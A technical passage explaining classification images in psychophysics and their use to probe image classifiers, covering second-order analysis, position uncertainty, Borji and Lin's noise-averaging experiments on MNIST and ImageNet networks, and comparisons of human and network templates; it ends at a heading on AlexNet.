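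Complex cells in the visual cortex are units of this kind. They respond to a bar or edge in much the same way whether it is bright or dark. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, gives them as an example of neurons that no weighted sum of pixels can describe.

### Second-order analysis

Although both means are zero in this example, the noise differs between the two answers. The pixel's variance is 1.86 on A trials and 0.14 on B trials, because the A trials contain the values far from zero and the B trials contain those near it. A second-order analysis compares the variances and covariances of the noise between the two answers.

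The analysis needs covariances because some classifiers leave every variance unchanged. If a classifier answers A when two pixels have the same sign and B otherwise, each pixel still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on both A and B trials, but the covariance between them is 0.64 on A trials and −0.64 on B trials.

Differentiating the Gaussian integral a second time gives the corresponding identity:

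covariance of n given label k = σ² · I + σ⁴ · ∇² log P(b)

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∇² is the table of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The first-order image gives the slope of the log probability at the base image, and the second-order analysis gives its curvature. In the blank-image example, the slope of log P_A is 0 and its curvature is 0.86, so the variance on A trials is 1 + 0.86.

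Response bias can also cause a difference in variance, so such a difference does not prove that the classifier is nonlinear. If a linear classifier gives answer A on only 10% of noise-only trials, the noise along its template has a variance of 0.17 on A trials and 0.71 on B trials. The two variances are equal when both answers are equally common. In experiments with two signals, Neri combines the covariances from the four kinds of trial with the same signs as in the four-cell formula for averages. For an unbiased linear observer, the differences then cancel and the second-order image is blank.

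The number of second-order values to estimate grows with the square of the number of pixels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 first-order values and 307,720 second-order ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion second-order values.

The signal in each value also becomes weaker. Suppose a classifier adds up m equally weighted pixels and answers A when the absolute value of the total exceeds a cutoff that splits the answers evenly. The experimenter needs about 22m² trials to give each covariance an expected z-score of 4, but only about 25m trials to give each pixel the same z-score when the classifier is linear. That is 52,000 trials compared with 1,200 for 49 pixels, and 13 million compared with 20,000 for 784 pixels.

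Looking for a whole pattern takes far fewer trials than testing every pair of pixels. Principal component analysis, which Murray includes among the methods for studying nonlinearity, can find the pattern of pixels along which the variances for the two answers differ most. If the classifier relies on a single pattern spread over all 784 pixels, a standard approximation gives an expected cosine of about 0.94 between the estimated and true patterns after 10,000 trials, about the same as for the classification image of a linear classifier. With fewer than about 1,100 trials, the estimated pattern is nearly all due to chance. The sign of the pattern remains unknown because this classifier responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

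### Detectors that accept a pattern anywhere

A more common problem is position uncertainty, which may have blurred the vernier images. The usual account is the MAX model, which Pelli described in 1985. In this model, the observer applies a copy of the template at every possible position, and the largest response determines the answer, as in the model that Barth and colleagues fitted to the vernier data.

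Some neural networks do something similar by design. Bibi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network that reads digits. Its convolutional layers apply the same small pattern at every position, and its max pooling keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood.

The gradient identity implies that the classification image of such a detector is a sum of shifted copies of the template, each weighted by how much its response affects the probability of the answer. If all positions have equal weight, the sum is the template blurred over the whole range of positions.

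The smearing also makes the image much fainter. Suppose the template is a single pixel, the noise has variance 1, no signal is present, and the criterion splits the answers evenly. With one possible position, the value in the classification image is 1.60. With nine positions, the value at each is 0.30, and with 27 it is 0.12. Reaching the same z-score takes about 170 times as many trials with 27 positions as with one.

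If a template has both positive and negative weights, they can cancel when shifted copies of it are averaged. For example, the pattern (−0.5, 1, −0.5) responds to a bright pixel between darker neighbours. When equally weighted copies overlap at successive positions, each pixel in the middle of the range gets 1 from one copy and −0.5 from each of two others, which add up to zero. Only pixels at the ends of the range keep any weight.

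*Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic* (2010) measured this smearing in people. Ten observers completed more than 110,000 trials in total. On each trial, they saw two brief displays of 27 vertical bars with random brightness and chose the display in which one bar had extra brightness added. Red markers showed whether this target bar could appear at 1, 3, 9 or all 27 positions. With one possible position, the classification image had a sharp peak at the target and shallow negative weights on either side. With all 27, it spread across the display and was about a tenth as strong.

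A second-order analysis was practical because 27 bars give only 378 values. The MAX model predicts that the difference in variance between answers will be positive everywhere, but with 1 or 3 possible positions it was negative beside the central peak. The study therefore rejects the MAX model for this task. It proposes that vision first transforms each bar's brightness nonlinearly, so that bright bars count disproportionately, and then takes a weighted sum. Both explanations are compatible with a smeared classification image.

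### Keeping a strong signal in place

Tjan and Nandy (2006), in *Classification images with uncertainty*, proposed a remedy called signal clamping. The experimenter shows a relatively strong signal, always at the same position, and analyses the different kinds of trial separately. Even if the observer monitors many positions, the copy of the template at the signal's position usually gives the largest response, so an error normally requires noise that cancels the signal there.

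Suppose the detector with 27 positions answers "present" when any pixel exceeds 2.4, and the signal adds 3 to one pixel.

| Signal | Answer | Share of that signal's trials | Mean noise at the signal's position | Mean noise at each other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "present" | 78% | 0.346 | 0.006 |
| Present | "absent" (error) | 22% | −1.215 | −0.023 |
| Absent | "present" (error) | 20% | 0.091 | 0.091 |
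| Absent | "absent" | 80% | −0.023 | −0.023 |

When the detector misses the signal, the average noise is a sharp negative image of the template, more than 50 times as strong at the signal's position as elsewhere. When the detector reports a signal that is not there, any of the 27 positions could have caused the error, so the average is faint and flat.

The signal has to be strong. If it added only 1, and the criterion split the answers evenly on noise-only trials, the ratio for missed signals would be 5 to 1. But a strong signal produces fewer errors, so the experimenter needs enough noise to keep the task difficult.

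Tjan and Nandy supported the method with mathematical analysis, simulations and experiments with people. With a strong signal, the error trials contained a clear negative image of the template for the signal that was shown, and a much fainter haze made up of all the templates that could have led to the wrong answer. Tjan and Nandy advise against adding the four averages in the usual way, because this mixes the clear image with the haze. In the example above, the four-cell formula would give each of the other 26 positions about 8.5% of the value at the signal's position. Using only the signal-present trials reduces that to 1.9%.

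The extent of the haze also shows how wide a range of positions the observer was monitoring. In the bar experiment, the images had sharp peaks when the noise was aligned on the target's position, whether the target could appear at 1 position or 27. The noise from displays without a target gave an estimate of the range each observer monitored, and on average this range widened as the markers moved apart.

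Signal clamping can still distort the recovered template. According to *Visual detection under uncertainty operates via an early static, not late dynamic*, it generally gives something closer to the template's autocorrelation, which is the sum of shifted copies of the template, each weighted by the template's value at that shift. This is probably because the signal also stimulates copies of the template centred slightly to one side. The autocorrelation is usually wider than the template and always symmetrical, so it would hide any asymmetry in the template. The paper treats the method as acceptable for the narrow target it used.

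When observers mark where they think the target is, their response gives the position. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* takes the trials on which the observer marked the wrong place, shifts each noise field so that the marked places line up, corrects for correlations in the noise and averages the results. This alignment keeps the template sharp without a strong signal at a fixed position.

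### One template or several for a category

Stimuli in the same category can look quite different. Psychologists disagree about whether people compare a new item with a single summary of the category, called a prototype, or with several stored examples. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin used classification images to test for a single template.

In their first task, a white square appeared in noise at one of four places: top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right. The observer answered only "top" or "bottom". An observer with a single template for "top" weights the two upper places equally. An observer with two templates, one for each upper place, can do better by using the rule

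evidence for "top" = log(e^L + e^R)

where L and R measure how well the stimulus matches the top-left and top-right templates.

For the observer with two templates, a small change in L has an effect proportional to e^L, and a small change in R has an effect proportional to e^R. If L and R are equal, the top left and top right have the same influence. If a signal at the top left makes L larger than R by 1, the top left has about 2.7 times as much influence as the top right. For the observer with a single template, the two places always have the same influence.

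Gold and colleagues therefore made a separate average for each of the eight combinations of signal and answer, then flipped and reversed these averages to combine them into one image. In simulations of 16,000 trials, the ratio between the image's values at the signal's location and at the neighbouring location was 1 for a model with a single template and about 2.5 for a model with several. Four people completed 4,000 trials each, and their combined ratio was also about 2.5. The two models strongly predicted opposite answers on 135 trials, and the people's answers matched the multiple-template model's predictions on 113 of them.

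The second task was to tell wide stripes from narrow ones when the stripes could tilt left or right. Three observers completed 15,000 trials each. Their classification images depended on the tilt of the stripes, which again rules out a single template. But the multiple-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the single-template model, and it predicted that observers would be influenced by a much wider range of tilts and stripe widths than they were. Gold and colleagues stress that they did not set out to find the observers' true model, or to compare prototype and exemplar theories systematically.

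The results show that a single weighted sum for each category isn't enough, but more than one alternative could explain them. The explanation supported by the bar experiment would produce a similar asymmetry. If vision exaggerates bright regions before adding them up, noise has more effect where the signal has already brightened the image, even if the observer has only one set of weights.

### When "template" is a fair name

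Comparing the images from signal-present and signal-absent trials is a simple test of linearity. The signal is in effect part of the base image, so the two groups of trials measure the gradient at different base images. For a linear classifier, both gradients are multiples of the same template. If the images differ in shape by more than sampling error, the classifier is not linear. The detector with 27 positions clearly fails this test, because its image has a single peak on signal-present trials and is flat on signal-absent trials.

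Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a faint signal moves the base image only a short distance, over which a curved boundary can look straight. A difference is also hard to detect with few trials.

Measured performance provides another check on whether an observer is linear. In white noise, an ideal linear observer uses the difference between the two signals as its template. Another linear observer's efficiency, the squared ratio of its d′ to the ideal d′, equals the squared cosine of the angle between its template and the ideal one, reduced by any internal noise. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler show in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency* that an experimenter can predict a noisy linear observer's efficiency from its classification image. If the prediction disagrees with the observer's measured efficiency, a linear template does not adequately describe the observer.

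A classification image can fairly be called a template if its weights are the same with and without the signal, apart from sampling error, and if they predict answers to new noisy images about as well as the classifier's own consistency allows. The name then applies to the task, base images and kind of noise tested. If the image fails either test, it is still an accurate estimate of the gradient of the log odds at one base image and noise level, but the classifier may not use those weights.

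Neri shows that a linear template that explains responses in one kind of noise may not explain them in another. Observers looked for the same vertical Gabor patch in four kinds of noise: random pixels, random vertical bars, mixtures of Gabor patches at different orientations, and mixtures with different stripe widths. The study collected 269,700 trials, including those from a second task and its variant. Within each kind of noise, the classification images from target-present and target-absent displays matched, the second-order images showed no structure, and a linear template predicted the observers' efficiency. Yet no single template, even followed by a nonlinear response, could account for the results from all four kinds. That required gain control, in which the strength of the surrounding stimulus adjusts how strongly the system responds.

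## Averaging noise labelled by image classifiers

In 2020, Borji and Lin published the first broad study applying classification images to neural networks at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They grouped noise images by the label a network gave them and averaged each group, using networks that classify handwritten digits, clothes, small colour pictures and photographs. The networks are small or old by current standards, but the results show how an average of labelled noise can match a classifier's rule or fail to match it.

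### A million noise images and ten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network, which labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then gave it a million images of white noise and averaged the images separately for each of the ten labels it assigned. By the gradient identity, each average shows how to change a blank image to make the corresponding label more likely.

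The network labelled most of the noise 8. Even so, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as their digits, and the shapes began to appear after about 10,000 images. Giving more weight to images the network labelled confidently made little difference. When Borji and Lin gave the ten averages to the network, it labelled all of them correctly except the average for 8, which it labelled 2.

Borji and Lin suggest that noise often gets the label 8 because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. The average for 8 came out worst because the averages, weighted by each label's share of the images, add up to the overall mean of the noise, which is a uniform grey. Suppose 8 received 80% of the images. Measured from that grey, the average for 8 would be minus one quarter of the average of all the other images. This would be a faint negative of the other nine digits, and it need not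 look like an 8.

### Looking like a digit and following the rule

Borji and Lin tested how much information the averages carry by using them as templates. They multiplied each test digit pixel by pixel with each average, summed the products and chose the label with the largest sum. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier with one set of pixel weights per label, which was right on 92.5% of the test digits. For comparison, they used the mean training image of each digit and the regression's own weights as templates.

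| Templates | Test digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Surprisingly, the averages from logistic regression classified digits much better than the network's averages did (first two rows), even though only the network's looked like digits.

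The average of the noise that a classifier assigns to a class can match the classifier's rule without looking like the class. A classifier that tells the letter O from the letter Q only needs to check for the tail. If it is linear, its average for Q shows a bright tail and no ring, because brightening the ring makes neither answer more likely. This average matches the classifier's rule exactly and sorts the letters well, even though it doesn't look like a Q. The mean image of many Qs does look like a Q, but it would be the same whatever rule the classifier used.

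Something similar may have happened with the digits. Pixels near the edge of the image are black in nearly every digit, so training a logistic regression does little to determine their weights. White noise varies as much at the edge as in the middle, so any arbitrary weights there appear in the averages and make them look less like digits. These weights do no harm when the averages serve as templates, because the pixels they multiply are black.

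The published accuracies limit how often each set of averages can give a test digit the same label as its classifier. The network was wrong on 0.8% of the digits and its averages were right on 25.8%, so the two agreed on at most 26.6%. The logistic regression was wrong on 7.5% and its averages were right on 47.6%, so they agreed on at least 40%. The logistic regression's averages, which did not look like digits, therefore agreed with their classifier more often than the network's did.

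The theory predicts this difference. A linear classifier with ten labels has a set of weights w_k for each label k, and it chooses the label with the highest weighted sum. The boundary between labels k and j is flat and perpendicular to w_k − w_j. Shifting the base image changes how often label k occurs only by moving noisy images across such boundaries, so

average noise for label k ∝ Σ_j a_kj (w_k − w_j)

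The sum runs over the other nine labels, and a_kj grows as the noise falls more often near the boundary between k and j. Each average is therefore a mixture of the classifier's real weights. This holds whether the base image is blank or contains a digit, although the proportions change. For the convolutional network, the averages describe the gradient near a blank image, and the gradient near a digit may be quite different.

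The regression's averages still did much worse than its weights. Two likely reasons are the unequal proportions in the mixture and the different lengths of the averages. Rare labels have longer averages, because noise gets a rare label only if it closely matches that label's weights. For a linear classifier with two labels, an average has a length of 0.80σ if its label occurs on half the trials and 2.67σ if it occurs on 1% of them. Multiplying by a longer average gives a larger sum, so this way of scoring favours rare labels. The weights themselves scored 83.8% instead of 92.5%, probably because the scoring left out the constant that the regression adds for each label.

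Borji and Lin also mixed the network's averages into other images and counted how often the network then gave the label of the average.

| Share of the average in the mixture | Mixed into noise | Mixed into a digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20.7% | 10.2% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

The averages changed the labels of noise much more easily than those of digits, as we would expect if they describe the gradient near noise. This is not conclusive, because a digit already contains strong evidence for its own label and noise does not, so almost any pattern would affect noise more. But the mean training images did much better on digits. At a share of 80%, they changed the label as intended 99.4% of the time, although they were computed without using the network.

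### Whether digit-like averages mean human-like features

Borji and Lin interpret the digit-like averages as a hint that convolutional networks extract features the way human vision does. In support, they report two other classifiers whose averages did not look like digits: a network with one hidden layer and no convolutions, and a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence. Neither labelled any noise image a 1.

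The hint is weak, because a classifier quite unlike human vision can also produce digit-like averages. For example, a classifier could compare each image, pixel by pixel, with the ten mean digits and choose the closest. This classifier is linear, with the mean digits as its weights, so the average of the noise it labels 3 is a mixture of differences between the mean 3 and the other mean digits. Many of these averages would probably be recognisable, even though the classifier has no features beyond single pixels.

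Convolution could also make the averages look more like digits just by making them smoother. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and pools neighbouring outputs, so adjacent pixels tend to have similar effects on the label. The averages then contain continuous strokes instead of speckle. An experimenter could test this by smoothing the averages from logistic regression and checking whether digits appear.

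Convolution does not reliably produce recognisable averages either. Borji and Lin's network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, was also convolutional, but its averages did not resemble the classes. They attribute this to the objects in CIFAR-10 being less well aligned than the digits in MNIST.

Borji and Lin also judged informally that the averages look like digits. They knew each average's label, and they did not ask anyone without that knowledge to name the digits. Even a blind test would only measure how much each average resembles its class. Testing whether the network and people use the same features would also require people's labels for noise.

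### From small pictures to photographs

For CIFAR-10, Borji and Lin gave the network a million white-noise images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours and averaged those that received the same label. Used as templates, these averages classified 23.7% of the test pictures correctly. The mean training images did only slightly better, at 28.7%. A frog or a truck can appear in many positions and colours, so matching pixels against a single template works poorly, and the low score does not show that the averages were inaccurate.

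Noise built from components of the training pictures raised the score for digits from 25.8% to 35.5% but lowered the score for CIFAR-10 from 23.7% to 21.7%. With this noise, the score for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, was 41.2%. A higher score does not prove that a template is more faithful, because correlations in the noise blur a plain average, and the averages may also pick up some of the look of the training pictures from the noise itself.

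The largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin took seven networks that other researchers had trained on it and had each label a million noise images, built from the same components as the structured noise for CIFAR-10. They used the resulting averages to label 50,000 test photographs, 50 from each category. Random guessing would get 50 right on average, or 0.1%.

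| Network | Accuracy of its averages | Photographs labelled correctly | Labels the network never gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.180% | 90 | 564 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.152% | 76 | 539 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.118% | 59 | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.104% | 52 | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 51 | 999 |
| MNASNet | 0.082% | 41 | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 37 | 994 |

If the guesses were independent, the number of correct guesses would have a standard deviation of about 7. Only the two ResNets are clearly above chance by that measure. But the measure is too lenient, because photographs of one category often share colours, so even an arbitrary template can match many of them at once. Averages computed from shuffled labels would show how often this happens.

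The noise images were also much smaller than the photographs the networks were trained on, at 32 by 32 pixels instead of 224 by 224. A ResNet shrinks its input 32-fold on each side before the final pooling, so a training photograph is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid of positions and a noise image to a single position. Borji and Lin chose the small size to reduce computation, and they suggest using full-size noise, or networks trained on small images, in future work.

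Using small images saved a modest amount of time. ResNet-152 labelled the million small images in two and a quarter minutes. Full-size images would take just under two hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Using them would also mean estimating 49 times as many values.

### Labels that noise never receives

If a network never assigns a particular label to a noise image, there is nothing to average for that label, and the method cannot show how the network recognises that category. DenseNet-201 used only two of its 1,000 labels, so its templates can classify at most 0.2% of the photographs correctly, however faithful they are. For ResNet-152, which used 436 labels, the limit is 43.6%.

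SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each gave a single label to all one million noise images. With only one template, the scoring should have assigned the same label to every photograph and been right exactly 50 times. The published accuracies correspond to 52 and 51 correct photographs, so the scoring must sometimes have assigned a label that had no template, perhaps because it treated the missing averages as blank images.

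Running more trials may not help. If a label does not occur in a million trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about three in a million, but it could be far smaller. Borji and Lin expect larger samples to cover more labels and improve the accuracy. This is plausible for the ResNets, which already used over 400 labels each, but less so for a network that gave the same label a million times.

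A rare label is much less of a problem than an unused one. Suppose a linear classifier without internal noise labels a million white-noise images of 784 pixels and gives one label to 100 of them. The expected cosine between the average of those 100 images and the template is 0.82, because noise only gets the label if it matches the template unusually well. If only ten of the million images get the label, the expected cosine is 0.45, and if only one does, it is 0.17. The calculation assumes that a single flat boundary separates images with the label from the rest, which may not hold for a deep network.

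The labels can be uneven. For Fashion-MNIST, the network classified 484,047 of the million structured-noise images as bags, 203 as sneakers and only three as sandals. An average of three images is still mostly noise, even if each resembles the template a little.

Experimenters can study unused labels in several ways. They can add the noise to a faint picture from the missing category, although the result describes the classifier near that picture. If the classifier returns a score for every label, they can pick two labels and record which scores higher on each noise image. This puts many images in both groups even if a third label always scores highest. However, the method requires more than the classifier's final answer, and it describes a comparison between two labels that the network would not actually use.

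### What responses to noise reveal about photographs

White noise looks nothing like the images these networks were trained on, so a network may respond to it in ways that have little to do with how it recognises photographs. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) showed 20 people and eight networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-152, photographs from 16 categories mixed with varying amounts of noise. They measured the share of photograph needed for 50% accuracy.

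| Type of noise | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| Noise with the smooth structure of natural images | 0.315 | 0.446 |

In white noise, the networks needed about twice as much of the photograph as people did. They also had more trouble with white noise than with smooth noise, while people had more trouble with smooth noise. The networks' difficulty with white noise surprised Jang and colleagues, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the white noise and leaves most of the object.

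The networks' mistakes matter most for classification images. When white noise made up half the image or more, the networks kept giving the same few labels, such as "hare", "cat" and "couch", while people's mistakes were spread more evenly over the categories. A classification-image experiment with pure noise has no photograph left at all, so its labels may mostly reflect which category the network falls back on when its usual features fail. This would fit the many noise images labelled 8 or "bag".

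In a later experiment, Jang and colleagues compared people and networks photograph by photograph. They left out photographs from categories that the network strongly tended to assign to pure noise, because the network could have labelled those photographs correctly just by giving its usual label for noise.

Borji and Lin found a related difference inside their network for CIFAR-10. They averaged the outputs of four layers over noise images with a given label and compared the result with the same average over real pictures. The two averages were very similar in the last layer examined and less similar in the earlier ones. The similarity in the last layer is nearly guaranteed, because the network computes the label directly from that layer's output. In the earlier layers, noise labelled "car" and pictures of cars produced different responses, even though the network gave them the same label.

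Training on noisy images can make noise less unlike the images a network has learned from. Jang and colleagues retrained VGG-19 on a mixture of clean and noisy photographs, after which it recognised objects in noise better than any of the 20 people tested. It was also better than a version retrained only on clean photographs at predicting which photographs people found hard to recognise in noise (the correlations with people's thresholds were 0.53 and 0.24).

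Classification images from the retrained network would describe its responses to a familiar kind of input, but they would not explain the original network, because training on noise changed responses throughout the layers, particularly the middle and later ones. An experimenter who wants to understand an existing classifier has to keep its weights and choose stimuli that suit it, for example photographs with moderate noise added.

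### Averaging noise by the responses of single units

The same procedure works for a single unit inside a network, using the strength of the unit's response instead of a label. This is the spike-triggered average applied to an artificial neuron. Borji and Lin gave a million random images to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, then averaged the images, weighting each by the unit's response.

For a unit in the first layer, we can calculate what this should give. The unit adds up the weighted pixels of a small patch, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed function. If the noise is white and Gaussian with variance σ², then

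average of (noise × response) = σ² × (average slope of the function) × w

where w is the unit's set of weights, called its kernel. For a ReLU, the average slope is the share of noise images that make the total positive. The average is therefore proportional to the kernel unless the unit never responds to noise.

Borji and Lin say that the recovered filters are "exactly the same" as the kernels the networks had learned. Their evidence is pictures of first-layer kernels, and they don't measure the similarity. The claim is plausible for that layer, because with a million white Gaussian images, 25 weights and a ReLU that is active half the time, the expected cosine between the average and the kernel is above 0.9999. Recovering the kernels is a check of the method more than a discovery about the network, since anyone with access to a unit's responses can normally read its kernel directly.

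Later layers are harder to analyse this way. A unit in the second convolutional layer of the digit network responds to an area of 14 by 14 pixels, but its response depends on many rectified and pooled outputs of the first layer, so there is no list of 196 pixel weights to compare with the average. The average still gives the gradient of the unit's mean response to noise, but shifted copies of a pattern can blur or cancel, as they do for a whole classifier. Borji and Lin's averages for later layers show structures such as oriented edges, which other ways of visualising units also show.

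In the network for CIFAR-10, some ReLU units never responded to the noise, which left their filters blank. Borji and Lin therefore replaced ReLU in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that responds to negative totals too. This solves the same kind of problem as an unused label, but it also changes the network, so the new filters do not necessarily show what the unresponsive units in the original network respond to.

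### Noisy training samples, sounds and sleep stages

Another way to keep the stimuli close to what a classifier has learned is to add noise to its own training samples. Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, in *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation*, published in 2021, do this where the training samples are available and otherwise generate suitable noisy samples. They tested the approach on three classifiers:

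- a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits
- a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples, for telling speech from music
- a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for identifying sleep stages from recordings of the body's electrical activity.

The method is general enough to work on a random forest, which has no useful gradient because each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and its output changes in jumps. Noise added to the input still changes the answer on some trials, which is enough to estimate a classification image. For the convolutional network, Thoret and colleagues report that their results matched those of leading explanation methods.

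They distinguish discriminative information, the part of the input that most affects the decision, from represented information, the features most typical of each category. An earlier version of the paper calls the second kind canonical information. The distinction is close to the one between following the rule and resembling the class. For the classifier that separates O from Q, the tail is discriminative, while the represented information for Q could also include the ring.

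Represented information is the easier of the two to misread, because averaging whole noisy samples that a digit classifier labelled 3 mostly shows the 3s in those samples. Averaging the noise alone avoids this, but may show only the features that changed the classifier's answer.

The noise can be additive or take the form of bubbles, which are random windows that show parts of the input. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, proved that for linear observers with internal noise, bubbles reveal much less about how the observer processes a stimulus than additive noise does.

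Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, used the method to study a classifier whose features nobody knew in advance. They recorded 22 women reading aloud, first after a normal night in the laboratory and then after two nights with at most three hours of sleep. They described each 15 seconds of speech by its frequencies and by how quickly its loudness and spectrum varied. They then trained support vector machines to tell the recordings made before sleep loss from those made after it.

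The difference between the average sounds before and after sleep loss was small and unstructured. The classifiers' maps were clearer and suggested two changes, one in the slow rhythm and melody of speech and one in voice quality. The balance between the two varied widely among speakers. Only the changes in rhythm and melody were related to how sleepy the women said they felt.

The maps show what the classifiers used, which is not necessarily an effect of sleep loss. All the recordings without sleep loss were made on one day and all those with it on another. A classifier could have learned any difference between the days, including a slight change in the microphone's position, which could look like a change in voice quality. Thoret and colleagues interpret the voice-quality changes as effects of sleep loss that the speakers did not notice.

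The classifiers also generalised poorly to new speakers. Accuracy was 77% when recordings of the same women appeared in both training and testing, but fell to 56% when the tested speaker was absent from training, with chance at 50%. A map of the classifier for all speakers may therefore mostly describe how these particular voices changed. Classifiers for individual speakers avoid this problem, but each of their maps applies to only one person.

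### Transformers, vision-language models and speech

Most recent image systems use transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The closest recent work on transformers studies their features instead of their labels. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave white noise to eight transformers from the DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, which learn from images without labels. The features formed smooth patterns across the patches, such as waves or gradients, although the noise had no such structure.

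Lin and colleagues call such a pattern a template, but it is almost the opposite of the template in a classification image. Suppose the response to each noise image is T + E, where T is constant and E changes with the noise. They measure the share of the response that belongs to T. A classification image comes entirely from how the response varies with the noise, so T alone would not appear in it. In a classifier, T would act more like a response bias, or like the network's tendency to label noise as 8.

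The recurring pattern affected how the models handled photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3 model, 2% of the directions in feature space accounted for the pattern and contained 65% of the variation between patches of natural images. This made it harder to group patches that belong to the same object. After Lin and colleagues identified these directions from a single noise image and weakened them, a standard method located an object in 68.1% of photographs from one test collection, up from 42.5%. This is evidence that responses to white noise can reveal how a model behaves on photographs, at least when the noise exposes a tendency present for every input.

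The pattern was faint in the last layers of the original DINO models and strong in those of the newer ones. Lin and colleagues traced the difference to training the model to predict the features of hidden patches. They confirmed this by training otherwise identical models with and without that task.

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no classification images of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models' default answers would be an obstacle. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) asked such models to sort pictures, including patches of a single colour, into "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". The table gives the share of 400 single-colour patches that each model called human under three wordings of the question.

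| Model | Category names only | Names described as kinds of face | Also told that the picture may contain a face-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the experimenters asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the plain patches in its own words, it described a person in every one. If a model gave the same answer to all the noise too, there would be no second group to subtract, and so no classification image. Even when one wording produces both answers, another could produce a different image, because the question is part of the task. An experimenter would have to fix the wording in advance and check that both answers occur often enough.

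The same searches found no classification images of speech recognisers, although researchers still use the method with human listeners. *I Know You're Listening* (2025), a study of voices for robots, randomly varied the pitch and speed of short segments of French speech and asked people whether they heard "pull" (sweater) or "poule" (hen). In whole phrases, native French speakers heard "pull" more often when the word was higher-pitched and faster. Speed had a similar effect on listeners with a different first language.

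This design would suit a speech recogniser well, because each phrase has only 13 values for pitch and 13 for speed. If the recogniser were linear, had no internal noise and gave each answer half the time, about 175 phrases would be enough for an expected cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true templates.

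## Comparing the templates of people and networks

A person and a network can be equally accurate while using different parts of the image. Suppose the two signals in a two-pixel task are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the noise on each pixel has variance 1. A classifier that uses only the upper pixel is right on 69% of trials, and so is one that uses only the lower pixel. Their classification images differ, however, because each has weight only on the pixel its classifier uses.

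To compare a person's template with a network's, the experimenter gives both the same task, with the same signals and kind of noise, and adjusts the contrast of the signals until both reach the same accuracy, often 75%. The experimenter then compares the shapes of the two classification images, for example by correlating them pixel by pixel. Their amplitudes are harder to compare, because internal noise makes the person's image fainter.

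Sampling error lowers the correlation even if the two templates are identical. If the errors in the two images are independent,

expected correlation ≈ (correlation between the true templates) × c₁ × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the expected cosines between each image and the template it estimates. If c is 0.9 for the network and 0.5 for the person, identical templates give a correlation of only 0.45. A low correlation may therefore mean that the person and the network use different rules, or only that the person did not complete enough trials.

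### Illusory contours in people

A Kanizsa square consists of four discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed so that the cut-outs form the corners of a square. People see the sides of the square continue across the blank space between the discs, an effect known as illusory contours. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square seem to bulge ("fat") or narrow in the middle ("thin").

Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000), in *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, asked three observers to tell fat squares from thin ones in white noise. The discs were rotated by only 1.75 degrees, and each image appeared for half a second. Every observer completed 10,000 trials in each of five conditions. In one condition, thin lines joined the discs, so the square had real sides. In another, only the discs were visible. Two others made the square seem to lie behind a surface with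 four holes. In the last, all the discs faced the same way, so no square appeared.

Gold and colleagues also simulated an ideal observer. When no sides were drawn, it used only the edges of the discs, because the pixels between them carry no information about the answer. The human observers used the pixels between the discs, along the vertical sides of the square they saw. Their classification images were nearly the same as when the sides were drawn. When the discs all faced the same way, the observers relied almost entirely on the top-left disc.

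The images were noisy because there was only one trial per pixel, so Gold and colleagues smoothed them for display. Despite the noise, between 139 and 539 of the 10,000 pixels in each image passed the significance test, far more than the ten or so expected by chance.

The classification images show that noise in the blank space changed people's answers. This rules out the earlier possibility that people use only the drawn edges of the discs, and use them more efficiently when the discs form a square. It is less certain that the noise acts on contours. Keane, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields*, proposed that the influential regions correspond to the surfaces that distinguish the fat and thin shapes, which would still mean that people use blank parts of the image.

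### The same task for AlexNet

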